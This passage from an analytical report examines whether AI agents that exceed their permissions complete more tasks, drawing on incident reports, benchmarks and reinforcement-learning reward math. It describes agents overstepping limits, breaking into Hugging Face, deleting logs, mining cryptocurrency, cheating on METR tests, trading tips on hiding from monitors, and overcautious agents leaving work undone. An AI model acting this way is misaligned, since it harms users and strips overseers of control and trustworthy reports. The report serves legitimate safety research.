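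The log also records an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub credential to an internal computing cluster, and another that tried to restructure a live production database. Anthropic attributes both to overeagerness and says it documented the same pattern in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic collected 52 real overeager actions to test its automatic permission checker. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Anthropic says the set is small because each example requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and a person to capture and label it. The set can't be used to calculate how often agents overstep, because Anthropic picked out the examples rather than counting them over a known amount of work. It also omits any overstep that an employee approved without looking closely and nobody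 noticed later. There may be many of these, given how readily users accept permission prompts.

*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) describes an incident that may have cost a user money. On 10 July 2026, the user asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, once to check the design of an interface. The agent launched 826 further tasks, which extended into server infrastructure, login systems, auditing and the release of the software. It also switched to a more powerful model without authorization. The article estimates that the computing cost $78,000, with no spending cap or alert to interrupt it, and reports that the agent deleted most of the logs.

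If the account is accurate, the agent took extra resources on a large scale, with no sign that the request required them. But the $78,000 is an estimate from a little-known specialist website, and the agent was running on an early test version that most customers would not have used. The account is therefore weaker evidence than the cases that developers have confirmed about their own agents.

Public evidence about customers is probably scarcer in general. A developer can search the trajectories of all its internal agents, but a customer may notice only an unexpected bill or a missing file, and may prefer to settle the matter privately.

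### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, was more serious than most of these cases but is weaker evidence about ordinary work. Grigera Naón reports that OpenAI's agents bypassed internet restrictions during internal tests, used exposed credentials and security flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems, reached private data, and ran code on the company's servers.

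The agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation that scored how well they could hack. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had removed or reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. Hugging Face held a dataset of answers to the test, so breaking in was an easy way to score well. An agent told to attack computers may treat one more attack as part of the exercise, but an agent updating an app has no reason to see an attack as part of its task, and it normally works with its safeguards on.

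However, the evaluation did not authorize an attack on another company. AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn told Scientific American that this was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to complete the task. As in the other cases, the agents exceeded their permission in order to finish an assignment. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI describes persistence as valuable but able to amplify misalignment. OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot" about what capable agents can do without proper safeguards. The incident is mostly a lesson about capability, and it cannot show how often an agent with normal safeguards and a routine task would do anything similar.

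### What the published cases leave out

The public record contains the incidents that someone noticed and chose to publish. OpenAI's incident page listed 19 by mid-October 2026. Forlini reports that most took place in May or June but that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. Part of the list appeared on 16 September. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems at the time.

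The number of known incidents depends heavily on how thoroughly OpenAI looks for them. Știrile ProTV's *53 de imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT, divulgate de agenții OpenAI*, a Romanian article that draws on The Guardian, cites a person briefed on the matter who estimated that OpenAI had identified about two dozen incidents by mid-September. The total kept rising as staff went through the logs. OpenAI said the review would take months and that it had notified dozens of outside parties. The concentration of incidents in May and June could mean that its agents behaved worse then, or only that OpenAI has searched those months more thoroughly.

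Developers also decide which incidents are worth announcing. Between May and June 2026, AI agents used DseWiki, a mostly dormant German-language programming wiki, as a private message board. Fortune (2026) reports that independent researchers found more than 15,000 edits by the agents, which traded tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Anyone can edit the wiki, but its moderators had not agreed to this use and began to delete the pages. SiliconANGLE quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in publications such as system cards. The company said that it had changed its approach this year because misalignment had begun to affect the real world in new ways.

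A company that searches its agents' logs and publishes the problems it finds will look worse than one that does neither. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised OpenAI for describing problems in its internal use of agents and said there are "many counter-incentives" to doing so (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*). The fact that most cases come from OpenAI is therefore poor evidence that its agents overstep more than others do. According to DT Next, agents from Anthropic, Meta and Google have also broken into other systems without human knowledge.

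Independent researchers correct for some of this. Transluce found incidents that left traces in public web traffic, but nobody outside OpenAI could have found the deleted virtual machines that way. The broadest outside review of agents' conduct inside companies is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, studied the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours, which publishes research on careers and global risks, reports that METR catalogued 44 incidents of agents knowingly overstepping their instructions. In one, an OpenAI model tried to hack METR's own infrastructure after crashing the server that ran its task. In another, an Anthropic model escaped from a restricted environment onto the open internet.

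The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, although METR says they had no editorial control over it. METR also says that, except where the report notes otherwise, it redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This gives reasonable assurance about the conclusions, but the 44 incidents are only the known ones. 80,000 Hours thinks there are probably others the public has not heard about.

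Selection affects which kinds of cases are published, as well as how many. When an agent is refused access, stops and tells its user, there is no incident to report, so the published cases cannot show how common that response is. A small overstep that helps finish a task may also go unnoticed, as the spending from the test wallet did for three months, while an attack on a government website attracts attention even if it fails. The published cases are therefore a poor sample for judging how often overstepping succeeds.

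## Does exceeding permission raise the completion rate?

Whether exceeding permission helps an agent finish more tasks depends mainly on how many of the tasks are blocked without it. If an agent can finish a task with the access it was given, extra access adds little.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two agents each attempt 1,000 tasks, 200 of which are blocked. Both finish 760 of the 800 open tasks. Agent A stops at every block and reports it, so it scores 76%. Agent B takes access it was not given, finishes 150 of the blocked tasks and scores 91%. If the set had contained only the open tasks, both agents would have scored 95%.

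Exceeding permission raises the completion rate by b × q, where b is the share of tasks that are blocked and q is the share of blocked tasks that the agent finishes by exceeding its permission. For Agent B, the gain is 0.2 × 0.75, or 15 percentage points. If 1% of the tasks were blocked, it would be less than one point.

Overstepping can also make an agent fail tasks it would otherwise have finished. If it fails a share d of the open tasks this way, the net gain is b × q − (1 − b) × d. With 1% of tasks blocked, failing one open task in 100 would more than cancel Agent B's advantage.

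### When no task is blocked

In AuthorizationBench, b is zero because every task has an authorized path, which another model confirmed by following it from start to finish. The formula therefore predicts no gain from exceeding permission, and Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between exceeding permission and completion across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and harness (p = 0.99).

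Individual trajectories also show little link between exceeding permission and completing the task. Agents exceeded their permission in 1,209 of the 6,327 trajectories that completed the task (19.1%) and in 106 of the 537 that did not (19.7%). GLM 5.3 overstepped most often but completed about 95% of its tasks, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Three of the four models were so close to 100% that there was also little room for a gain.

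This is good evidence that much overstepping is useless to the agent, at least when no task is blocked.

### When every task is blocked

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite case with 97 scenarios set in seven fictional organisations. Each scenario gives the agent an ordinary assignment and one item it must leave alone, such as a payment that still lacks a signature. The agent can meet the goal in full only by breaking the rule that protects the item. The people who could approve an exception are away, and the agent cannot message them, so its only other option is to stop short and report.

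The researchers ran 12 open models with and without pressure to persist. Under pressure, the instructions told the agent not to stop until the task was fully done, and the software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. When a rule appeared only in an internal document, agents broke it in 32.2% of runs without the pressure and 43.6% with it. When the user stated the rule in the request, the rates were 4.7% and 8.5%.

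No agent could fully meet the goal without a violation, so an agent's completion rate could not exceed its violation rate. When agents were under pressure and the rule was in a document, the violation rate was 1.0% for GLM 5.3 and 89.7% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. A grader that checked only whether the agent had fully met the goal could rank gpt-oss-120b far ahead because of its violations.

The experiment was designed so that agents could complete the blocked task only by committing a violation, and it estimates how often they will do so. Without the pressure, six models broke document rules in 50% to 66% of runs and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%. Not knowing the rules explains little of this. Under pressure, 98.3% of the document-rule violations came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning.

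GLM 5.3 overstepped more than any other model in AuthorizationBench and less than any other in Unfinished-Bench. The two benchmarks use different harnesses, but Unfinished-Bench also writes its limits down, while AuthorizationBench leaves most of them unstated. An agent that does too much when no limit is stated may still respect one it has read. A developer therefore cannot estimate how an agent will behave on blocked tasks from how often it oversteps on open ones.

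Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models, and their agents had no way to ask for help. In an ordinary office, someone who sees that a payment lacks a signature can often get the signature and continue. When that is possible, a completion rate that counts every stop as a failure overstates how many tasks go unfinished because an agent stops.

In two other benchmarks, agents completed tasks despite taking unauthorized actions. *μ-Bench* (2026) tests voice agents that serve several people at once, and counts tool calls made under the wrong person's identity or beyond the speaker's authority. Episodes with one such call still passed a check of the outcome 39.0% to 61.6% of the time. The call may not have been necessary in those episodes, so the figures show only that an outcome check can miss it. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), something the agent was working on changed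 owner without notice, so an earlier approval no longer covered the agent's action. All five models tested still completed most of their tasks. Agents stayed within their authority more often when notified of the change, so some of these cases are closer to honest mistakes than to deliberate oversteps.

### The same agents with and without restrictions

A limit can also reduce completion without blocking a task outright, by closing the easy route and leaving a harder one. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured both effects. They ran 12 agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of jobs that an agent does by typing commands into a computer. Each agent attempted every task three times under each of three policies:

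- full administrator access
- an ordinary user account
- a strict policy, based on common enterprise controls, that also restricted the network and most of the file system

The operating system enforced the limits, and the agents discovered them only when an action failed.

Every agent finished fewer tasks under the strict policy than with full access. The loss ranged from 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5 to 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. These losses are slightly overstated, because the checks for some tasks rejected valid solutions that the agent had stored in an unexpected place.

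The policy completely blocked seven of the 89 tasks. The researchers confirmed that the other 82 still had a permitted solution, and divided them by whether the benchmark's reference solution still worked.

| Tasks | Number | Success with full access (%) | Success under strict policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution still works | 50 | 73.8 | 71.8 |
| Only another solution works | 32 | 70.3 | 54.5 |
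| All solvable tasks | 82 | 72.5 | 65.1 |

Most of the loss on solvable tasks came from those where the usual route was closed. The agents rarely gave up on these tasks. The share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, and most of the added failures were agents that ran out of time or submitted a wrong solution. When the researchers ran one agent 100 times on each of two tasks under the strict policy, it usually looked for another way, such as rebuilding a missing tool from its source code. Its median cost per run roughly tripled, even on the task where its success rate held up.

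The agents with full access stayed within their permissions, because the test allowed them to use it. The experiment therefore measures how much access raises scores, and the effect of exceeding permission has to be inferred. If the strict policy had been a written rule instead of a technical barrier, an agent that ignored it would presumably have scored as high as it did with full access, so the gain could be as large as 7.1 to 18.3 points, depending on the agent. The gain would be smaller under a looser policy, and perhaps also on most customers' tasks, which may need less access than Terminal-Bench's do.

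### Does restraint cost completed work?

Agents that overstep may also finish more tasks because they are less cautious, rather than because the forbidden access helped them. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) pairs a suspicious task with a legitimate twin. GPT 6 Astra and GPT 6.1 Sol had the top safety score, 0.991 out of 1, but finished only 84.2% and 88.4% of the legitimate twins. Four models in the Seed family finished 90.6% to 95.7% of the twins, but took prohibited actions in 16.8% to 37.3% of the suspicious runs.

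Gemini 4 doesn't fit the apparent trade-off between safety and task completion. It was about as safe as GPT 6 Astra but handled both tasks correctly in 92.6% of pairs, compared with 83.3% for Astra. Cautious agents therefore leave some work undone unnecessarily.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling agents to use less privilege lowers their completion rate. They reran ToolPrivBench, in which a low-privilege tool is always sufficient for the task but fails on the first call. One version of the instructions told agents to use the minimum privilege and, after a failure, to retry the tool or try others at the same level. The table gives the percentage of the 544 scenarios in which each model finished the task, and the percentage in which it used any high-privilege tool.

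| Model | Finished, ordinary instructions | Finished, least-privilege instructions | High privilege, ordinary instructions | High privilege, least-privilege instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 99.4 | 98.9 | 87.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.0 | 93.0 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.8 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.0 | 71.3 | 12.9 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.8 | 82.7 | 70.4 | 71.7 |
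| GPT-5.2 | 66.9 | 73.7 | 16.0 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 66.7 | 86.0 | 62.9 | 67.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.9 | 32.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

With ordinary instructions, the three models that completed the most tasks also used high privilege most often, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked last on both measures. Claude usually tried each low-privilege tool once, got three temporary errors, then stopped and reported the failure. It lost those tasks by not retrying, so its low completion rate doesn't show that avoiding high privilege makes a model finish less often.

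The least-privilege instructions raised completion for four models and lowered it for the other four, by 0.5 to 10.7 points. GPT-5.2 and Claude finished more tasks while using high privilege less. The instructions combined a rule about privilege with advice to retry, and the advice may account for most of the improvement. Although the benchmark tests only whether agents prefer high privilege, the results show that they can often finish tasks without it.

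The researchers also ran three small models with tools that never failed, a comparison missing from the original benchmark. With working tools, Qwen3-30B-A3B used high privilege in 6.1% of scenarios, against 87.7% when the tools failed at first. Qwen3-8B showed a similar difference. These models use high privilege mainly in response to an obstacle.

Training can improve restraint and completion together. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to finish tasks with no more authority than they need. Its rate of safe success on tasks it had not seen in training rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. Errors involving excess authority fell from 4.6% to 0.8%, which is too little to explain most of that gain, so the model must also have become better at the tasks themselves. These figures come from one selected training run,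 and other runs may have done less well.

### When a test counts cheating as success

How a test treats rule-breaking can greatly change a model's score. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. METR gives a model software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds about half the time. A horizon of 11 hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person 11 hours, however long the model takes.

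METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, about 24 times the first figure.

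METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, so the suite provides little evidence about a 270-hour horizon. Time horizons are imprecise even without cheating. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks raises the estimates by 28% to 47%, though this is small compared with the 24-fold gap.

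OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, so the June figures come from an older version of the test.

Cheating and exceeding permission overlap. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. This was both cheating and exceeding permission, because the test was meant to keep that code from the model.

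But an agent can cheat without taking any access it was not given. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes agents that may have used an image generator to fake a 3D rendering for a freelance job. The agents were allowed to use the image generator, but the client would not have received a real rendering. The OpenAI agent that restarted a data job with credentials it had found exceeded its permission without cheating, since it did get the job running.

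An agent that cheats gets the score without doing the work, while an agent that oversteps on a blocked task may deliver exactly what the user asked for. METR's figures combine the two, so the jump to 270 hours does not mean that breaking rules let GPT-5.6 Sol finish that much more real work. The jump does show that a grader that tolerates rule-breaking can make a model look far more capable. Some models would benefit more than others. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 has an 11% probability of cheating and Grok 78%.

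### When overstepping gets in the way

Some agents exceed their permissions because they have lost track of the task. At high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash often kept exploring its surroundings in AuthorizationBench instead of finishing. It reached the 35-step limit in 22% of runs, and most of those runs ended with the task incomplete. In its worst configuration, about a third of all runs ended unfinished without any overstep, while at most 4.9% of runs in any configuration ended unfinished with an overstep. The exploring itself seems to have kept the model from completing those tasks, and the oversteps were mostly a side effect.

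An agent can also waste effort on a barrier it cannot pass. In the restricted runs of Davidovich and colleagues, an agent that met a network block had 10.5 network actions refused on average. On tasks whose usual route was closed, failed runs contained 2.7 times as many refused actions as successful ones. The researchers treat this as an association, because harder tasks could cause both more refusals and more failures.

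Persistence takes a lot of computation even when it works. In Unfinished-Bench, pressure to continue raised the median number of tokens (word fragments) that a model processed per run from 255,000 to 934,000. An agent with a fixed token budget might finish fewer tasks overall if it used that many on each blocked task.

Exceeding permission can also destroy something that the task or another user needs. The OpenAI agent that removed code from the wrong virtual machines was no closer to finishing its assignment. A completion rate would count this as one unfinished task and leave out the damage.

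### How large the gain could be

Combining two of these studies gives a rough estimate of the gain. The strict policy in *Permission Denied* blocked 7 of 89 tasks, or 7.9%. Under pressure to persist, the models in Unfinished-Bench broke document rules on 43.6% of blocked tasks. If an agent finished that share of the blocked tasks by breaking rules, its completion rate would rise by about 3.4 points. The studies use different models and tasks, and not every violation leads to a finished task. The estimate also leaves out tasks where a limit closes only the easy route, which would raise it, and the effort lost to wandering, which would lower it.

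Even a three-point gain could change the order of agents that score within a few points of each other. But the gain is well established only for tasks that an agent cannot finish any other way. For tasks where the permitted route is merely harder, the gain can reasonably be inferred from how much worse agents do after losing access. AuthorizationBench found no gain when the permitted route was easy. None of these studies measures what share of the tasks customers delegate is blocked, and the size of the advantage in real use depends mostly on that share.

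## Does training on completed tasks teach agents to exceed permission?

Training on completed tasks can teach an agent to exceed its permission if some tasks are blocked and the grader checks only whether the agent finished. This follows from how the training works, but the evidence from real training runs is weaker. Developers have mostly described incidents and suspected causes, which does not show how much the training contributed.

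### How a successful overstep becomes more likely

An agent's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Together they set the probability π(τ) that the agent produces a given trajectory τ. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the same task n times, the grader gives each attempt a reward R, and the training software changes the parameters θ by

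Δθ = η × (1/n) × Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄) × ∇ log π(τᵢ)

Here R̄ is the average reward of the n attempts, η sets the size of the step, and ∇ log π(τᵢ) is the change in the parameters that makes attempt i more likely. The update makes attempts that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Tu and Tu, as well as Yang and colleagues, trained agents to use less privilege with versions of this update, using eight attempts per task.

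Suppose a task is blocked. In seven of eight attempts the agent stops and reports the problem, and in one it finishes the job with a credential nobody gave it. A grader that checks only the result gives that attempt 1 and the others 0. The update compares each reward with the average, 1/8, so it makes the attempt that used the credential more likely (with a weight of 7/8) and each honest report less likely (with a weight of 1/8). Nobody told the agent to take credentials, but doing so is the only way to earn a reward on this task.

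If all eight attempts stop at the block, every reward equals the average, so the update is zero. This kind of training therefore can't reinforce an overstep the agent never tries. A more capable model will probably try more oversteps, and succeed more often, because it knows more ways around a limit.

Training could make rare overstepping more common, slowly at first and then quickly. In the simplest model, one parameter controls the probability p that the agent crosses the limit on a blocked task, and the average push from training towards crossing is proportional to p × (1 − p). That push is about 25 times as strong when p is 50% as when p is 1%. The behaviour would also appear only on blocked tasks, so a developer who sampled trajectories early in training could easily miss it.

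When a task has an easy authorized route, an attempt that oversteps and one that doesn't both earn a reward of 1, so the update favours neither. AuthorizationBench suggests this is common, since its agents completed tasks about equally often with and without an overstep. The update reinforces every step of a successful attempt, so it sometimes reinforces an overstep that didn't help. But useless oversteps also appear in failed attempts, so over many tasks the effects should roughly cancel.

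Some tasks fall between these cases because the authorized route is open but long. In *Permission Denied*, agents that had to work around a restriction often ran out of time, so a shortcut would have raised their success rate. Many developers also have reason to reduce the reward for long or repetitive work, as both least-privilege studies do. This makes a forbidden shortcut more valuable, unless the reward also penalises the shortcut.

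### How large a penalty has to be

Let s₁ be the agent's chance of finishing a task if it exceeds its permission, and s₀ its chance if it doesn't. The grader detects an overstep with probability c and then deducts a penalty λ. With a reward of 1 for finishing, an agent that oversteps can expect s₁ − cλ and an agent that stays within its scope can expect s₀. Overstepping pays when

s₁ − s₀ > c × λ

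On an open task, the gain on the left may be close to zero, so even a small penalty will outweigh it. On a blocked task, s₀ is zero, so the gain equals s₁. If an agent can finish 75% of blocked tasks by overstepping, and the grader detects every overstep, a penalty of more than 0.75 makes stopping the better choice.

Detection is rarely that good. Tu and Tu cite estimates that Claude Code's automatic permission checker missed 17% of the 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's own test and as many as 81% of the relevant actions in an outside test. The checker works in a product and does not grade training runs, but a developer might face miss rates in the same range. At a 17% miss rate, the penalty in the example would have to exceed 0.9. At 81%, it would have to exceed 3.9, almost four times the reward for finishing the task.

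A developer might instead give no reward to any attempt in which the grader detects an overstep, much as METR counts detected cheating as failure. This is not enough on a blocked task, because an agent that stops gets nothing, while one that oversteps gets s₁ × (1 − c), which is above zero unless detection is certain. To make stopping the better choice, the grader must either deduct points for the overstep or award points for stopping and reporting the problem.

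A heavy penalty also has drawbacks. If the grader penalises innocent attempts with probability f, overstepping raises the expected score when s₁ − s₀ > (c − f) × λ, so false alarms weaken the deterrent. They also teach the agent to avoid actions that the user would have welcomed. Undetected oversteps score λ more than detected ones, so training could favour oversteps that are hard to detect. A larger penalty would strengthen this effect if detection did not improve.

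### The ROME agent

The ROME agent's cryptocurrency mining is the most widely reported case of an agent taking resources during training. *Let It Flow* (2025) is the technical report on ROME, which its developers built for programming and other computer work and trained partly by reinforcement learning. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the incident to wider attention that March and describes the developers as affiliated with Alibaba.

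Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged security violations from the team's training servers. The researchers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred over several training runs. When they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, the suspicious traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. According to the logs, the agent itself had connected a server to an outside address in a way that could weaken the team's control, and had used some of the processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. The firewall also recorded attempts to reach the company's internal network.

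No prompt had asked for any of this, and the agent did not need it to finish its tasks. The team calls the actions "instrumental side effects" of an agent using tools under reinforcement learning. Under the update described above, mining would become more likely only if attempts that included it tended to score higher, and the team reports no evidence that they did. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* presents the mining as a way to get a high score, which goes further than the team's account.

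The ROME paper also gives no count of the episodes and no comparison with the same model before reinforcement learning. The model had already learned from a large number of example trajectories, many of them written by stronger models, and may have picked up the behaviour from those examples or from its original training text. Reinforcement learning might then have contributed only by giving the agent many opportunities to run code. ROME is good evidence that agents can take resources during training without being told to, but poor evidence that rewarding finished tasks taught the agent to do so.

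*Let It Flow* also warns that fragile tests and vague task descriptions can reward flawed work, teaching an agent to exploit the grader's weaknesses instead of solving the task. To prevent this, the researchers filtered their training examples in four stages, the last of which had experts inspect a sample by hand. The filtering was a precaution and does not show how often the problem arises.

After the mining incident, the team also wrote training tasks that contain traps. In one kind, changing protected system files looks like a convenient way for an agent editing code to finish its task. The team then generated example trajectories for later training in which the agent avoids the trap.

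### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about their training

A reinforcement learning environment contains the task, the tools and the grader. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have both cited their environments as a source of their agents' misconduct. Fortune describes the underlying problem as reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A misconfigured environment had given the models internet access, and Anthropic had switched off their cyber safeguards for the tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company then stopped using its higher-risk environments on unreleased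 models for several weeks. Most of the reinforcement learning has since resumed.

In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic writes that it has renewed its efforts to fix and remove environments that "incentivize misaligned behaviors". It also admits that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added several tests, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no solution within the agent's allowed scope. The exercise tests agents on a blocked task, where a grader that checked only the result would be most likely to reinforce an overstep.

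Anthropic's admission is fairly credible because the company has little to gain from blaming its own training. But a flawed environment may also be a more comfortable explanation than an unreliable model, because a company can repair or remove an environment. The admission also doesn't distinguish agents that take access they weren't given from agents that only game a test, since "misaligned behaviors" covers both.

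OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 includes a measurement taken during training. A monitoring model read the agent's chain of thought for signs that it was reasoning about how it would be graded, rewarded or monitored. The amount of such reasoning varied greatly between sets of training tasks and rose slightly overall as training went on. OpenAI does not yet understand these changes. An agent that thinks about its grader may be better able to satisfy the grader without doing what the user wants, but thinking about the grader is not itself exceeding permission.

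OpenAI suspects that serious misbehaviour increased from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol because the newer model is more persistent. The blogger thezvi similarly argues that OpenAI trained its long-running model to keep working without giving up, and that the model applied the same persistence to the limits of its sandbox.

If this is right, an agent could learn to overstep without ever meeting a blocked task in training. It would learn to try one approach after another on tasks that have a legitimate solution, where persistence is useful, and later treat a security control as one more obstacle. Removing blocked tasks from training would then not be enough, because the developer would also have to teach the agent which obstacles it may not work around.

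The benchmarks give this explanation mixed support. In Unfinished-Bench, pressure to persist made agents break more rules, but that pressure came from the instructions and the software around the agent, not from training. In AuthorizationBench, more reasoning made GPT-5.6 Sol overstep less, although a persistent agent had little reason to look for a way around a limit in that benchmark.

### Whether agents simply forget their instructions

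Agents may also overstep because they forget what the user told them. OpenAI found this problem on long runs and reduced it through training. If forgetting is the cause, an agent that remembered the limit would respect it, and the reward for finishing tasks is not responsible.

If agents overstep because they forget a rule, they should do so late in a long job and seldom just after reading the rule. Some cases fit this poorly. Many agents in ToolPrivBench switched to high-privilege tools within five turns, most of the sampled violations in Unfinished-Bench came from agents that had written the rule down, and OpenAI's long-running model openly explained that it was getting past a security scanner.

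Forgetting is more plausible in jobs that last for hours or days, which the benchmarks do not cover. It may also have the same cause as the other oversteps. An agent that forgets the goal will usually fail, so training rewards remembering it. If the grader checks only the result, training does not reward remembering a limit. OpenAI's success in training the model to remember is consistent with this, but also with the model having had a weak memory.

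### Rewarding agents for using less privilege

If a score that leaves out permission can encourage agents to exceed it, a score that includes permission should be able to discourage them. Two studies tested this on small models.

Yang and colleagues first trained three models on about 2,000 example trajectories in which an agent considers how much privilege each tool carries. They then used reinforcement learning on about 1,200 further tasks. An agent earned 1 if it finished a task using only low-privilege tools, and 0.3 if it tried all of those tools without success, even if it then used a high-privilege one. It earned −1 if it used a high-privilege tool too early, and 0.1 in most other cases, such as stopping without success. The −1 applied even if the agent completed the task, and the adjustments for length and efficiency were too small to outweigh it.

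The training software could identify the high-privilege tools, so detection was certain. In the break-even formula, c was 1 and the penalty was much larger than any possible gain.

With training, Qwen3-8B's rate of unnecessary high-privilege use on ToolPrivBench fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. Among the two smaller models, the rate after training was 39.7% for Qwen3-4B and 18.9% for a version of it that reasons at length before acting. The models mostly kept their general ability, although Qwen3-4B's score on a tool-selection test fell from 79.4% to 76.1%.

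One example shows the change in Qwen3-4B. A user asked the agent to correct an article's publication time, but the ordinary tool returned a message that the service was temporarily unavailable. Before training, the agent reasoned that an administrator tool could write any value without the usual workflow, and used it. After training, it reasoned that the user was probably not an administrator and submitted an ordinary correction request, which worked on the second try.

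The simulated tools behaved the same way in training as in the benchmark, which makes the result less impressive. The models may have learned to avoid unnecessary privilege, but also that retrying always works in this setting. With real tools, a second attempt often fails too.

Ordinary safety training did not have the same effect. Yang and colleagues also tested AgentAlign, which trains agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut the harmfulness score of the model Qwen2.5-7B from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of unnecessary high privilege rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. In a second model the rate fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. A request to correct an article's timestamp is harmless, so an agent trained to refuse harmful requests has no reason to hesitate over it, even if it then uses more privilege than the task needs.

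Tu and Tu used a more detailed score. Each task has a "sufficient-authority envelope", the authority it reasonably needs on six dimensions: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting many things at once, and leaving lasting changes. Software between the agent and its tools rates every action before it runs and again from its effects. The score penalises only authority beyond the envelope. If the software blocks an action, the attempt still counts against the agent.

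The full reward combines eight terms:

| What the grader measures | Weight |
|---|---|
| Task finished | +0.60 |
| Evidence supports the answer | +0.20 |
| Agent correctly asked a person for help | +0.10 |
| Authority beyond what the task needs | −0.20 |
| Attempted actions that the software blocked, by severity | −0.75 |
| Reading forbidden material | −0.12 |
| Extra or repeated actions | −0.05 |
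| Malformed or unsupported actions | −0.05 |

The weight on excess authority is low compared with the weight on finishing. An overstep with an excess score of 1 and no other penalty would lower the reward by 0.20, but it would still raise the expected reward overall if it increased the chance of finishing by more than a third, even if detection were certain. However, the agent can always ask a person for help, and on tasks where that is the right response, the grader requires a justified request. An honest stop can therefore count as success, which removes the advantage that overstepping would otherwise have on blocked tasks.

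Tu and Tu trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,500 tasks and tested it on 500 others, in 2,896 attempts altogether. They counted a safe success when the model finished a task with adequate evidence and no excess authority. The safe success rate rose by 34 points, and roughly 30 of those came from finishing more tasks, since the overall completion rate rose from about 69% to 99%. Cases in which the model finished a task but used excess authority fell from 132 to 23. These counts leave out attempts in which the model exceeded its authority and then failed to finish the task.

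The trained model's restraint also extended to some unfamiliar tasks in the same test environment. On 200 tasks from families absent from training, it finished all 1,020 attempts safely, compared with 689 for the original model. The original model tried to read forbidden material 52 times on these tasks, and the trained model never did.

These results come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of test tasks, the three runs reached 86.0%, 97.6% and 86.3% safe success, against 61.7% for the original model. All three improved substantially, so the finding does not depend on which run was selected, but a typical run would have scored well below 98%. Tu and Tu attribute the instability of the two weaker runs to malformed tool requests in some unfamiliar tasks.

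The results were different on tests that other researchers designed. On ToolPrivBench with its ordinary instructions, the training had almost no effect. Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of which followed ToolPrivBench's style without copying its scenarios.

| Measure (%) | Original model | After 1,500 tasks | After 400 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success on Tu and Tu's own tasks | 64.4 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
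| Unnecessary high privilege on ToolPrivBench | 45.2 | 45.0 | 38.1 |
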